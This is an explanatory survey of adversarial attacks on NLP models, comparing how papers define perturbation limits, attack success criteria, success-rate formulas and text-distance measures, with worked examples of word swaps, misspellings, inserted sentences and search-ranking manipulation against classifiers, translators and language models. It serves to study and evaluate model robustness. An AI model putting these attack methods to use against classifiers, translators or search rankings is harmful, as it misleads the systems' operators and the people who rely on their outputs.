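# Adversarial examples in natural language processing: how attack success criteria and perturbation distances differ across papers

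## What is an adversarial example in text, and why is a small change hard to define?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, or written from scratch, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In natural language processing (NLP), the computer processing of human language, the input is a text, such as a film review to label as positive or negative, a sentence to translate, or a paragraph with a question about it. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a sentiment classifier labels the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but labels it negative with 100% confidence when "Spotless" replaces "Perfect". The alteration is called a perturbation, and the classifier under attack is called the victim model.

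The victim model is clearly wrong here, because spotless acting is good acting. Other cases are much less clear, and researchers have never agreed on how much of a text an attacker may change or what the change must preserve. Much of the difficulty comes from computer vision, where the idea of a "small" perturbation began.

### The image norms and their purpose

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change in pixel values that would make the network assign each one to a chosen wrong class. They found such a change for every sample they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. In one set of pictures, the network classified every altered image as an ostrich.

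An image is a list of numbers, so "smallest" has a ready meaning. Write δ for the list of differences between the altered image and the original. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three measures in common use, all of them norms, that is, ways of giving a list of numbers a length:

- L0 is the number of pixels that differ, however much each one changes.
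- L2 = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) is the straight-line distance between the two images.
- L∞ = max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|) is the largest change to any single value.

An attack must then keep one of these distances below a limit, usually written ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justify L∞ by how digital images are stored. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to a smaller change, even one that affects every pixel.

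The main purpose of ε, the limit on perturbation distance, is to keep the original label correct, rather than to hide the change. To count an error, a researcher needs the right answer for the altered input, which nobody has labelled. *Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes a mistake as a difference between the model's output f(x) and the output f\*(x) of an oracle, an ideal judge that gives the right answer. It points out that f\* is often unknown or ambiguous for a perturbed input. (Malware is an exception, because a disguised virus is still a virus.) Researchers therefore copy the original label and rely on the distance assumption, which is that the label still applies if the change is small enough.

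Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial example", calls it a common misconception in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that perturbations should be small in order to be imperceptible. He would rather test a model on every possible input, and uses a size limit only to mark the range within which a known label can be assumed to hold. In his example of handwritten digits, the closest pair of different digits, a 4 and a 9, are 2.83 apart in L2, while a 4 covered in random noise is 4.8 from its clean version. An L2 limit that allows the noisy 4 would therefore also allow a 4 to be changed into a 9. L∞ ranks these changes correctly, with the noisy 4 at a distance of 0.3 from its clean version and the closest pair of different digits 0.76 apart. On this view, a norm is useful if it separates changes that keep the label from changes that alter it, and L∞ does so mainly for recognising objects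 in images.

### Why the norms do not carry over to text

A person can't see a pixel shift by 1/255 but can see a changed letter. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) therefore start from the premise, in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, that all changes to a text are perceptible. Words are also discrete, with nothing halfway between "good" and "great", so an attacker cannot nudge a word slightly in whatever direction raises the model's error, as image attacks do with pixels. Jia and Liang (2017) observe in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* that changing even one word can drastically alter what a paragraph means. In an example from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie" should change the model's label.

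Lp norms are therefore hard to apply to text. L0 can still count changed characters or words, and Ebrahimi and colleagues use it that way for characters. But Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) object in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* that the count is the same for a synonym and an antonym. They also say that L∞ may fail because it requires a size for each change, and a misspelled word that is missing from the model's dictionary has no known vector from which to calculate one.

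The usual way round is to turn words into numbers first. An embedding is a vector, often of a few hundred numbers, that a trained model assigns to a word, and words that occur in similar contexts receive similar vectors. Researchers compare two such vectors p and q by their straight-line distance or by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, for which Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, give the formula:

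cos(p, q) = (p₁q₁ + … + pₙqₙ) / (√(p₁² + … + pₙ²) × √(q₁² + … + qₙ²))

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine similarity of 1 although they are √5 apart. A sentence encoder maps a whole sentence, rather than a single word, to one embedding, so the cosine gives a single similarity score for two sentences.

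Word embeddings place words in a continuous space, but closeness in that space does not guarantee similar meaning. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts, so their vectors can lie close together. Alzantot and colleagues therefore adjust their word vectors by counter-fitting, a method that pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. Even then, a sentence may read as nonsense if every word is replaced by a near neighbour, so they add a language model to filter out words that do not fit their surroundings. Rival attacks reviewed in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) still rely on embedding distance and on cosine similarity to the original.

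### When the right answer may have changed

The distance assumption is thus less reliable for text than for images, yet the standard notation relies on it. Zhang and colleagues define an adversarial example x′ by the conditions f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y, where y is the label of the original. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines the altered text as having the original's true label. A prediction f(x′) ≠ y therefore counts as an error even if the oracle would give x′ a new label.

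Henderson and colleagues say this is likely to happen when a sentence is on the border between two sentiments, where a small change may validly shift the label. One film review from their experiments seems to fit. The attacked classifier gives "the transporter is as lively and as fun as it is unapologetically dumb" a 0.99 probability of being positive. Replacing "dumb" with "ineffective" lowers the probability to 0.01. Only one word in thirteen has changed, and a sentence encoder puts the two versions at a cosine distance of only 0.13, where 0 would mean no difference in direction. By the formula, the attack has succeeded. But "unapologetically dumb" is partly a compliment to an action film and "ineffective" is not, so a fair reader might well move the review from mildly positive to negative. The classifier's new label may therefore be correct, even though such a large change in probability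 looks unreasonable.

Requiring an altered text to keep the original's meaning does not guarantee validity, the property that the original's correct answer is still correct for the altered text. The requirement mostly works for sentiment, but it can fail for other tasks. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical task of sorting passages into Modern and Early Modern English, in which changing "why" to "wherefore" may preserve the meaning but change the correct label. An altered text can also be valid without keeping the original's meaning, as when an attacker adds new information to a paragraph but the answer to the question about it stays the same.

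In practice, people take the place of the oracle, and they make mistakes too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that perturbed images that transfer well between vision models also influence people who have little time to look. Goodfellow therefore treats human labels as an approximation to the truth, perhaps the best available for recognising objects, but does not define the truth by human perception.

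### The parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues break a text attack into four parts, and their TextAttack software rebuilds sixteen published attacks from them. The goal function tests the victim model's output to determine whether the attack succeeded. Constraints are conditions the altered text must meet, such as a minimum similarity to the original. A transformation generates candidate alterations, and a search method selects which to pursue.

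TextFooler, the attack behind the "Spotless" example, combines a search method, a transformation, constraints and a goal function. The search method ranks words by their importance to the victim model's prediction and works through them greedily. For a word such as "perfect", the transformation proposes neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space. The constraints rule out any candidate whose embedding is too far from the original word's, whose part of speech differs, or which gives the modified sentence an embedding with too low a cosine similarity to the original sentence's. The attack runs the remaining candidates through the victim model, and the goal function is met once the predicted label changes.

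In the notation of *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, an attack on a victim F succeeds if G(F, x′) and every constraint Cᵢ(x, x′) are true. This definition doesn't include the oracle, and G depends only on the victim's output, so any confidence that the old label still holds has to come from the constraints, which are adjustable. Alzantot and colleagues acknowledge that allowing a larger share of words to change would have raised their success rate and lowered the average quality of the texts.

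Transformations fall into four broad families, two of which are character attacks and word substitution. Character attacks misspell words in ways that a reader can correct. Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto, and the classifier's label went from World, at 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, at 95%. Word substitution replaces words with synonyms or near-synonyms. Alzantot and colleagues changed "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "horrific acting, horrific plot", along with a few other words, and the model's label for the review went from negative to positive.

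Insertion and removal leave the remaining words unchanged. Jia and Liang took a paragraph stating that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38 and appended a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean and his jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The model now answered "Jeff Dean" when asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The last family, paraphrase, rewords the whole sentence. For example, "The acting was flawless" might become "Nobody in the cast put a foot wrong." Counting changed characters would make this pair far apart and the "mooP" pair almost identical, though the paraphrase is arguably the more natural text. But good paraphrases are hard to generate automatically because, as Jia and Liang note, most edits to a sentence change its meaning.

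### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a particular wrong label chosen in advance. The two are equivalent when there are only two labels, as in most sentiment tasks. With more labels, a targeted attack is harder. It is also the only useful kind for someone trying to get past face recognition, because being mistaken for a random stranger wouldn't grant them access. In translation, a targeted attack may try to make a chosen word appear in the output.

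Attackers also differ in what they know about the model they are attacking. In a white-box attack, they have access to its internal workings. Ebrahimi and colleagues use the gradient of the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, to estimate in one pass which single character change would increase the loss most. In a black-box attack, they can't see inside the model. Alzantot and colleagues, for instance, can only submit texts and see the predictions with their confidence scores. Goodfellow complains that authors use "black box" inconsistently, for anything from no information at all to generous querying, and asks them to state exactly what access they allow.

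Whether an attack can query the victim model affects the results enough to make a comparison misleading, even when the limits on the text are identical. Jia and Liang ran two versions of their sentence-adding attack with the same pool of human-approved sentences. One adds a sentence at random, without access to the victim, while the other tries each available sentence on the victim and keeps the one that gives the worst answer. For an ensemble of BiDAF models, a reading-comprehension system, the F1 score (here, a measure of overlap between the given and the correct answer) fell from 80.0 to 46.9 under the random version and to 34.2 under the querying version.

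### Early definitions

Henderson and colleagues collected eleven definitions and descriptions from earlier papers, which differ on what the perturbation has to be like. They propose a score that relates the change in output to the change in input.

Some definitions require that people not notice the change. Szegedy and colleagues wrote of an "imperceptible" perturbation, which made sense for their images. Kuleshov, Thakoor, Lau and Ermon applied the condition to language in 2018, describing adversarial examples as "maliciously crafted inputs that are undetectable by humans". If every change to a text is perceptible, hardly any altered text can meet that condition when a reader can compare it with the original. The wording did not last, and Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, refer only to perturbations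 that cause an algorithm to produce undesirable behaviour.

Other definitions require a small change without mentioning an observer. In 2016, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow described adversarial examples as the result of "small perturbations to the input designed to significantly increase the loss". This definition does not require a wrong prediction, since the loss can rise a good deal while the predicted label stays correct.

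A third group places no condition on the change. Ebrahimi and colleagues require only that inputs be "maliciously designed to cause poor performance", and OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) requires only that an attacker intended to cause a mistake. Goodfellow, who helped write OpenAI's definition, stresses the word "intended". If an input had to cause an error to qualify, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%. The broad definition also includes failed attempts, which makes it possible to report a meaningful success rate.

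The definitions probably differ because researchers had different attackers in mind. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes five kinds of attacker, who differ in how much freedom they have. The first must make a change that nobody can detect, and the second may change anything as long as the content of the given input survives. The third can submit any input that looks genuine, the fourth any input that carries a required payload, and the fifth any input at all. The paper's example of content preservation is a pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter. Viewers can see that the picture has been cropped, but they do not mind. Morris and colleagues adapted the scheme to language as constraints on meaning, grammar, overlap and suspicion. Their equivalent example is a person who distributes illegal PDFs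 to readers who know the text has been altered and care only that it still means the same.

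## What must the model do for an attack to count as a success, and how is the success rate calculated?

Papers on text attacks use many goal functions to decide whether an attack has succeeded. In an appendix to *Adversarial Gain*, Henderson and colleagues tabulate the criteria of thirteen early papers. They list a change in the predicted class for six papers, a change in the loss for two, and a change in the model's confidence for two. The other three criteria are a lower toxicity score, a lower F1 score, and a change in BLEU, a score for machine translation.

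The table is a useful guide to the variety of criteria, but some of its entries are misleading. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018), which attacks models that translate or summarize, measures success by which words appear in the output. It uses BLEU only to compare the altered input with the original, but the table lists a change in BLEU as its criterion. Dasgupta and colleagues studied entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They reordered words so that the correct relation changed, which means a model is wrong if it keeps its old answer, but the table lists their criterion as "change in class".

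### Classification

Most attacks on classifiers count as successful if the model outputs any wrong label. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an entailment example in which the attacker replaces the full stop after "people" with a "g". This changes the prediction of BERT, a widely used language model, from the correct label, "entailment" (92% confidence), to "neutral" (58%). The change counts as a success for an untargeted attack, but not for a targeted one that aims for "contradiction".

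Lowering the model's confidence in the true label is a different criterion from making its prediction wrong. In a task with two labels, a fall in that confidence from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the prediction correct, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 flips it. Chen and colleagues train their attacker with the reward C(y | x) − C(y | x′), where C is the victim's confidence in the true label y, but they count a success only when the predicted label is wrong. Some of the loss and confidence entries in the table of thirteen papers may likewise describe what the attacker optimizes rather than the test of success.

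Some classifiers give a text several labels at once, so an attack may remove some of them and leave others. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, give partial credit in such cases. If O is the set of labels for the original text and A the set for the altered text, the attack scores

1 − |O ∩ A| / |O|

and the success rate is the average score over all texts. For example, if a classifier first labels a message "joy", "surprise" and "love", and then only "joy", the attack scores 2/3. An average of 50% may therefore mean that half of the texts lost all their labels, or that every text lost half of them. Added labels have no effect on the score. A classifier that keeps a correct "joy" and adds "anger" has made a mistake, but the attack scores 0.

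Large language models classify text by writing out a label, and Wang and colleagues count any change in that label as a success. These models sometimes write a label that is not on the list of allowed labels, such as "happy" when the list has "joy". Read literally, the criterion counts a change from "joy" to "happy" as a success, although the two words mean nearly the same thing.

### Question answering

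Jia and Liang's attack on reading comprehension has no yes-or-no test. They report the model's average score on the altered questions, which they call adversarial accuracy. In the formula that Henderson and colleagues quote from them,

Adv(f) = (1 / |D|) × Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

p is a paragraph, q a question about it and a the correct answer. A is the attacker, who returns an altered version of the three, v is the score of model f on that version, and the sum runs over the test set D.

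With F1 as the score, v lies between 0 and 1 for each question. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives. Suppose the correct answer is "John Elway" and the model answers "Elway". Then P = 1, R = 1/2 and F1 = 0.67, even though the answer isn't wrong. The average can therefore fall because the model gives wrong answers or because it gives shorter or longer versions of the right ones. The drops that Jia and Liang found are probably too large for this to matter much, but a drop of a few points would be hard to interpret.

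### Translation and summarization

A sentence can have many correct translations, so most criteria rely on BLEU, which measures how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. According to Henderson and colleagues, the *HotFlip* researchers counted an attack as a success if BLEU fell by more than some threshold. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) uses the relative fall, (b − b′) / b, where b is the score of the original translation and b′ the score after the attack. A fall from 40 to 28, for example, is a relative fall of 0.3. In the paper's main setting, the attack roughly halves the score on average, and the relative fall exceeds 0.3 for more than 90% of the altered sentences, so the success rate at a threshold of 0.3 is above 90%. A threshold of 0.5 would presumably give a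 much lower rate for the same translations.

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) argue in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* that a fall in BLEU doesn't distinguish good attacks from poor ones, because it is too easy to achieve. Their French-to-English system scores about 37.5 on clean text, 4.3 when the attacker uses the model's gradients to choose one character to change in every word, and 7.0 when the attacker changes characters at random. When the attack swaps neighbouring letters in German text, random swaps lower BLEU slightly more than gradient-chosen ones (to 4.7, against 4.9). Some mistranslations are also worse than others. In 2017, Facebook's system translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest, whereas "fish bicycle" would have been harmless.

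They therefore set the attacker a narrower task, which is to remove one word from the translation and leave the rest alone. Let T be the original translation, T_adv the translation after the attack, and T_p the perfect result, which is T with a blank in place of the target word. The attack succeeds if

BLEU(T, T_adv) / BLEU(T, T_p) ≥ α

where a higher α demands that more of the sentence survive. BLEU thus has the opposite role here, because a large fall makes the attack fail. Taken alone, the formula would even pass an attack that did nothing, since BLEU(T, T) is 1, the highest possible value. Ebrahimi and colleagues presumably check first that the word has gone.

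In a harder version of the task, the attack must replace the word with another, and T_p contains the new word. In one German example, a misspelling of "Feministin" turned "a safe feminist" into "a safe ruin" and changed nothing else, for a ratio of 1.00. In another, "competition" became "throwaway planet", for a ratio of 0.70. An attack that only had to remove a swear word also garbled the end of the sentence, for a ratio of 0.52. With α at 0.6, only the first two attacks would count as successes.

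The success rate also depends on which new word the attacker must produce. In most of these tests, it is the model's second most likely word at that point. If the attacker must instead produce the hundredth most likely word, the success rate is more than ten times lower. Michel and colleagues (2019) evaluate attacks on translation differently, by comparing the meaning lost in the output with the meaning lost in the input.

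Cheng and colleagues do without BLEU on the output side. They considered three goals:

- The output differs from the original output in any way. They dismiss this goal as trivial, since their attack easily reaches 100% and the changed words may be as unimportant as "the" and "a".
- The output has no words in common with the original output.
- The output contains one, two or three words chosen in advance, anywhere in the sentence.

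Cheng and colleagues tested the no-overlap and keyword goals on 1,000 news items from Gigaword, a summarization dataset. The attack met the no-overlap goal for 86.0% of the items, and the keyword goal for 99.8% with one keyword, 96.5% with two and 43.0% with three. The success rate of one attack on one model can therefore range from 43.0% to 99.8%, depending on the goal. The items averaged 30 words, of which the attack changed about two for one keyword and about nine for three. In these results, the keyword goal was harder than the no-overlap goal only with three keywords, although Cheng and colleagues describe it as harder in general.

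The no-overlap goal is also looser than its name suggests, because it only requires each word of the new output to differ from the word in the same position in the old one. In one of their translation examples, "Ein Kind im Wasser" becomes a sentence that begins "Kinder sind in der Wasser". Both contain "Wasser", but it has moved from fourth place to fifth. An attack would also succeed if it only made the model add "president" to the front of "milosevic orders army back to barracks".

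### Ranking

Search engines often use a neural model to rank documents for a query, and an attacker may want to move one document up the list. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) do this by adding a single word close in meaning to the query as a whole, and they count any rise as a success. Their best method succeeds 91% of the time on one benchmark, with an average rise of about 13 places in a list of 100. A rise from 70th to 57th place makes no difference to a reader who looks only at the first ten results. Karmakar and colleagues argue, however, that many search systems work in stages and drop the lower candidates early, so a shift in the middle of the list may still decide which documents reach the next stage.

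Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, state the attacker's aim as a place among the top k results, yet calculate the success rate from any rise. They had a language model write sentences to insert into documents, and for each document kept the sentence and position that worked best. They tried this on 5,000 documents that began in the last five places of a list of 1,000:

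| Starting rank | Any rise | Top 50 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–100 | 99.7% | 93.1% | 62.2% |
| 996–1000 | 99.9% | 49.4% | 29.1% |

By the official success rate, the lowest-ranked documents are slightly easier to promote than the others, but a document in 1,000th place has almost no room to fall. They reach the top ten only about half as often as the 5,000 documents that began between 51st and 100th place. The top-ten share seems a better measure of what an attacker would gain, and it, rather than the official rate, matches the aim in the paper's own definition.

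### Success without an error

An attack can meet any of these goals without the model making a mistake. In Seq2Sick, for example, one goal was to make an English-to-German system produce the words "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits"). The attack changed "A toddler is cooking with another person" to "A dog is sit with another", followed by a placeholder for an unknown word. The system then produced "Ein Hund sitzt mit einem anderen" and the same placeholder, which Henderson and colleagues point out is a correct translation of the new sentence. They distinguish between making a model produce a certain output, which may be right, and making it err in a way that produces that output. The keyword test does not separate these cases because it checks only whether the words appear.

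Other examples in the paper are nearly as doubtful. To get "police arrest" into a summary of a report about food shortages in North Korea, the attack put "detectives" and "apprehended" into the first few words. The altered input was nonsense, but a summary of it that mentions police and an arrest is not unreasonable. Cheng and colleagues defend the quality of their altered texts with a sentiment classifier, whose prediction changed for only 2.2% of 500 sentences from the summarization task. This is weak evidence that the meaning survived, because sentences with different meanings can have the same sentiment. The toddler sentence would probably pass this test too, since a toddler cooking and a dog sitting are both emotionally neutral.

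The no-overlap goal can fail in the same way. Henderson and colleagues reran the attack on Gigaword, where one item was about the leading scorers in the Bundesliga, the German football league, "after saturday 's third-round games". When the attack replaced "games" with "periods", the summary changed from "games standings" to "Scorers after third-round period". The two summaries share no words, so the attack meets the goal, but the second is still acceptable and arguably better than the first. In another item, the summary changed from "hamas pm insists on release of soldier" to "haniya insists gaza truce efforts continue". The meaning is clearly different, yet the attack fails under a strict count of shared words because both summaries contain "insists". It succeeds under the position test, since "insists" moved from third place to second.

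A changed score also doesn't always mean that an attack caused an error. Hosseini and colleagues (2017) lowered the toxicity scores that Google's Perspective service gives to comments, partly by negating phrases. A comment that says someone is not an idiot should score lower than one that says he is, so the change could be entirely correct, as Henderson and colleagues note.

Some researchers guard against such cases by restricting the input. Ebrahimi and colleagues reject any character change that produces a word in the system's vocabulary. Otherwise an attacker could change the German "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked) and count the attack as a success when "nude" appears in the English translation. Bigdeli and colleagues discard inserted sentences that answer the query or contain it, because such a sentence might justify the document's higher rank. Karmakar's one-word attack has no equivalent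 rule. A ranking model that moves a document up for mentioning the query's subject is doing roughly what its designers intended, and its mistake, if there is one, is moving the document up too far.

### From successes to a success rate

Even when two papers agree on what a success is, they may divide by different numbers. Take a test set of 1,000 inputs, of which the victim model classifies 900 correctly. The attacker leaves the 100 errors alone, attacks the 900, and flips 450 of them to a wrong label. This one run supports at least four figures:

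| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flips over attacked inputs | 450 / 900 | 50% |
| Flips over all inputs | 450 / 1,000 | 45% |
| All final errors over all inputs | (100 + 450) / 1,000 | 55% |
| After-attack accuracy | (900 − 450) / 1,000 | 45% |

Papers may report any of the first three as the attack success rate (ASR). Some recent work also requires that a flipped text remain valid, which lowers the numerator. After-attack accuracy always equals the original accuracy multiplied by the share of attacked inputs that did not flip, here 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. It matches the second figure only because the attacker flipped exactly half of the correct inputs.

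Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *LimeAttack*, use the third calculation. For a dataset D of texts X with true labels Y, a victim F and an attack A, their formula is

ASR = Σ 1[F(A(X)) ≠ Y] / |D|

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. If D is the whole test set, the result is simply 100% minus the after-attack accuracy. An attack that returned every text unchanged would then score 10% in the example. This sits oddly with the introduction to the same paper, where Zhu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as slightly altered versions of correctly classified samples. By that description, the 100 initial errors could not produce any. If they had removed those errors from D beforehand, the same formula would give 50%.

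The choice of formula can reverse which of two models looks more robust. Suppose a second model classifies only 600 of the 1,000 inputs correctly, and the attacker flips 240 of these. The second model is more robust when the rate is flips over attacked inputs (40% against 50%), but less robust when the rate counts all final errors (64% against 55%). The first rate measures how often an attack overturns a correct answer, and the second measures how often the model is wrong under attack. A company choosing between the two models would probably care more about the second rate, while a researcher comparing two attacks would want the first.

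Dividing flips by all inputs is harder to recommend. By that measure, the second model's rate is 24%, which is low only because the attacker had fewer correct answers to overturn. Ebrahimi and colleagues divide by all the sentences in the test set, but this is less of a problem because their attacker only has to remove or replace a word in the translation, whether or not the original translation was right. Jia and Liang's adversarial accuracy is also an average over the whole test set, so it should always appear beside the score on the unaltered questions, as it does in their paper.

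After-attack accuracy can be ambiguous too. Chen and colleagues define it as the fraction of adversarial documents that still receive their correct label. If the attacker makes no adversarial versions of the 100 texts the model already gets wrong, the accuracy is 450/900, or 50%, rather than 450/1,000, or 45%.

### The true label or the first prediction

The formula in *LimeAttack* compares the final prediction with the true label, but elsewhere in the paper Zhu and colleagues state the attacker's goal as F(X′) ≠ F(X), a change from the model's first prediction. The two conditions can disagree only when the first prediction is wrong. Suppose a classifier files a sports article under business. If it files an altered version under sports, the attacker has reached the stated goal, but the formula doesn't count an error because the new prediction is correct. If the altered version stays under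 business, the formula counts an error even though the attacker hasn't reached the goal.

The difference affects few inputs when the victim model is accurate, but it can dominate the result when the victim is weak. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also states the goal as a change from the original prediction, and defines the success rate only as the proportion of successfully misclassified examples. One of its victims is Qwen2.5, a small language model used to sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics without any training for the task. Its accuracy was 23.7% before the attack, and the reported success rate is 93.5%.

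The 93.5% success rate could have been calculated in several ways. In a test set of 1,000 questions, the model gets about 237 right before the attack. If the rate covers only those 237 questions, the attack caused errors on about 222 of them. If the rate is the share of all questions that the model gets wrong after the attack, about 763 of the 935 errors were there before it, and the attack added about 172, or 73% of the 237. If the rate is the share of predictions that changed, some of the 935 changes may have been corrections.

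The second reading seems most likely. Liang and colleagues write that their metrics follow those of LimeAttack, and every success rate in their main results is higher than the victim model's initial error rate, as it must be if the rate includes those initial errors. Gemma 3, another small model, misclassifies 80.4% of the Yahoo questions before any attack, and the eight attacks against it have success rates between 82.8% and 88.7%. If this reading is right, the best attack on Gemma 3 added only about 8 percentage points of error, and the 88.7% mostly reflects the model's inability to do the task. The paper's conclusion that untrained language models are highly vulnerable would then need other evidence, at least for this dataset.

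### Inputs left out of the count

Language models may also refuse to answer. Liang and colleagues exclude inputs that trigger a refusal when evaluating these models. This is reasonable if the model refuses the original text, since there is no prediction to overturn. The right treatment is less clear when the alteration causes the refusal. Suppose the model in the 1,000-input example refuses to label 90 of the 450 altered texts that the attack failed to flip. If a refusal counts as a failed attack, the success rate over attacked inputs stays at 50%. If it counts as a success, because the model no longer gives the right answer, the rate is 540 / 900, or 60%. Excluding the refusals gives 450 / 810, or about 56%.

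Researchers can exclude texts before the attack begins. For SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, Liang and colleagues sampled only sentences longer than ten tokens (words or pieces of words), because the attack could not alter shorter ones within its limit on the share of changed words. The resulting success rate doesn't measure how the attack performs on short sentences, which may well be the hardest to attack. Their attack also stops early on texts whose label seems unlikely to change. Those texts should stay in the denominator as failures, since removing them would raise the success rate without changing any more labels.

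### Query budgets

Most researchers set a query budget, which limits how many texts a black-box attacker may send to the victim model. In the attack of Chen and colleagues, an attempt fails if the prediction has not changed when the budget runs out. The success rate therefore depends on the budget as well as on the victim model. Liang and colleagues allow 100 queries per text in their main tests. They also tried budgets from 50 to 500 on two datasets, and found that their attack's success rate rose with the budget and that its lead over rival methods held or grew.

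Wang and colleagues tested their attack with one altered text per message and with up to five, counting a success if any of them worked. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the average success rate on a dataset of emotional messages was 45.5% with one attempt and 69.4% with up to five. If the five attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 95%, so for some messages every altered version seems to fail. Repeated attempts raise the same problem for attacks on chat models, whose answers can vary even when the prompt does not.

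The query budget usually covers only the queries made during the attack itself. The one-attempt version of Wang's attack, for example, first uses the victim's labels for 50 texts to train a substitute model. Chen and colleagues don't count the queries used to train their attacker on a victim's responses, arguing that running the training victims offline takes few resources. For entailment, the training victim is the same BERT classifier they later attack. Their trained attacker reduces BERT's accuracy on entailment datasets to about 2% within 20 queries, whereas PivotAttack's reported success rate against BERT on one of those datasets, SNLI, is 25.8% with 100 queries. These results are weak evidence of which attack is better, because the two attacks work under different conditions. Chen's attacker has access to the victim's confidence scores and may insert almost any token, including misspellings,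 while PivotAttack gets only the predicted label and must choose from near-synonyms.

The average number of queries or changed characters also depends on whether failed attacks are counted. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that removing a word from the translation of a French sentence took an average of about 2,300 queries with gradients and 8,900 without, including failed attacks. Their averages for changed characters, 1.9 and 7.7, cover only the attacks that removed the word. An attack that succeeds only on easy sentences can therefore appear to need very small changes.

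## How is the distance between two texts measured, and what does each measure miss?

An attack's constraints limit how far the altered text may be from the original, but researchers measure that distance in many ways. They count changed characters or words, count the short sequences that the two texts share, or compare embeddings. These measures can give different results for a single changed word. In the sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", changing "film" to "films" or "movie" leaves the advice mostly intact, while changing "Skip" to "See" reverses it.

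### Counting edits

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. To find it, a program fills in a table in which D(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of string a and the first j characters of string b. It starts with D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, and calculates every other cell as

D(i, j) = min( D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c )

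where c is 0 if the i-th character of a matches the j-th of b, and 1 if not. The three options are a deletion, an insertion, and a substitution or match.

Turning "film" into "films" takes one insertion. Turning it into its synonym "movie" takes five edits: replacing "f" with "m", inserting "o" and "v", replacing "l" with "e", and deleting the final "m". Turning "Skip" into "See" reverses the advice but takes only three edits, so a limit of four would allow that change and forbid "movie".

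Edit distance suits misspellings better, since a typo that readers can correct is usually one or two edits from the correct spelling. But a single edit can also produce a different word, as when changing one letter turns "The film is not worth seeing" into "The film is now worth seeing".

The perturbation rate counts words instead:

perturbation rate = number of words changed / number of words in the original

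All three changes to the example have a rate of 1/10, or 10%, because the rate, like L0, ignores what replaced the original word.

Researchers also divide the edit distance by the length of the text, so that they can compare long and short texts. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Reviewer*, a study of attacks on language models that review scientific papers, use

modification rate = Δ(s, s′) / ((|s| + |s′|) / 2)

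where Δ is the number of changed characters and |s| is the length of sentence s. For the film example, the rate is 1.9% for "films", 9.5% for "movie" and 5.8% for "See". Lin and colleagues include only the sentences that the attack altered, so a rate of 10% doesn't mean that a tenth of the paper changed.

One attack, StyleAdv, rewrites sentences in the style of the Bible and has an average rate of 131%. This is odd because a true edit distance can't exceed the length of the longer string. A pair of sentences could reach 131% only if one were at least 1.9 times as long as the other, but the StyleAdv example in the paper only adds a few words. Perhaps the count treats each substitution as a deletion plus an insertion, or the software matched some sentences with the wrong originals.

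### Shared sequences of words and characters

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or characters. BLEU, which the last section described as a score for translations, can also compare an altered input with its original, as Cheng and colleagues did. Its formula is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where pₙ is the share of the altered text's n-word sequences that also occur in the original. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 unless the altered text is shorter than the original. In that case it is e^(1 − r/c), with r the length of the original and c the length of the altered text.

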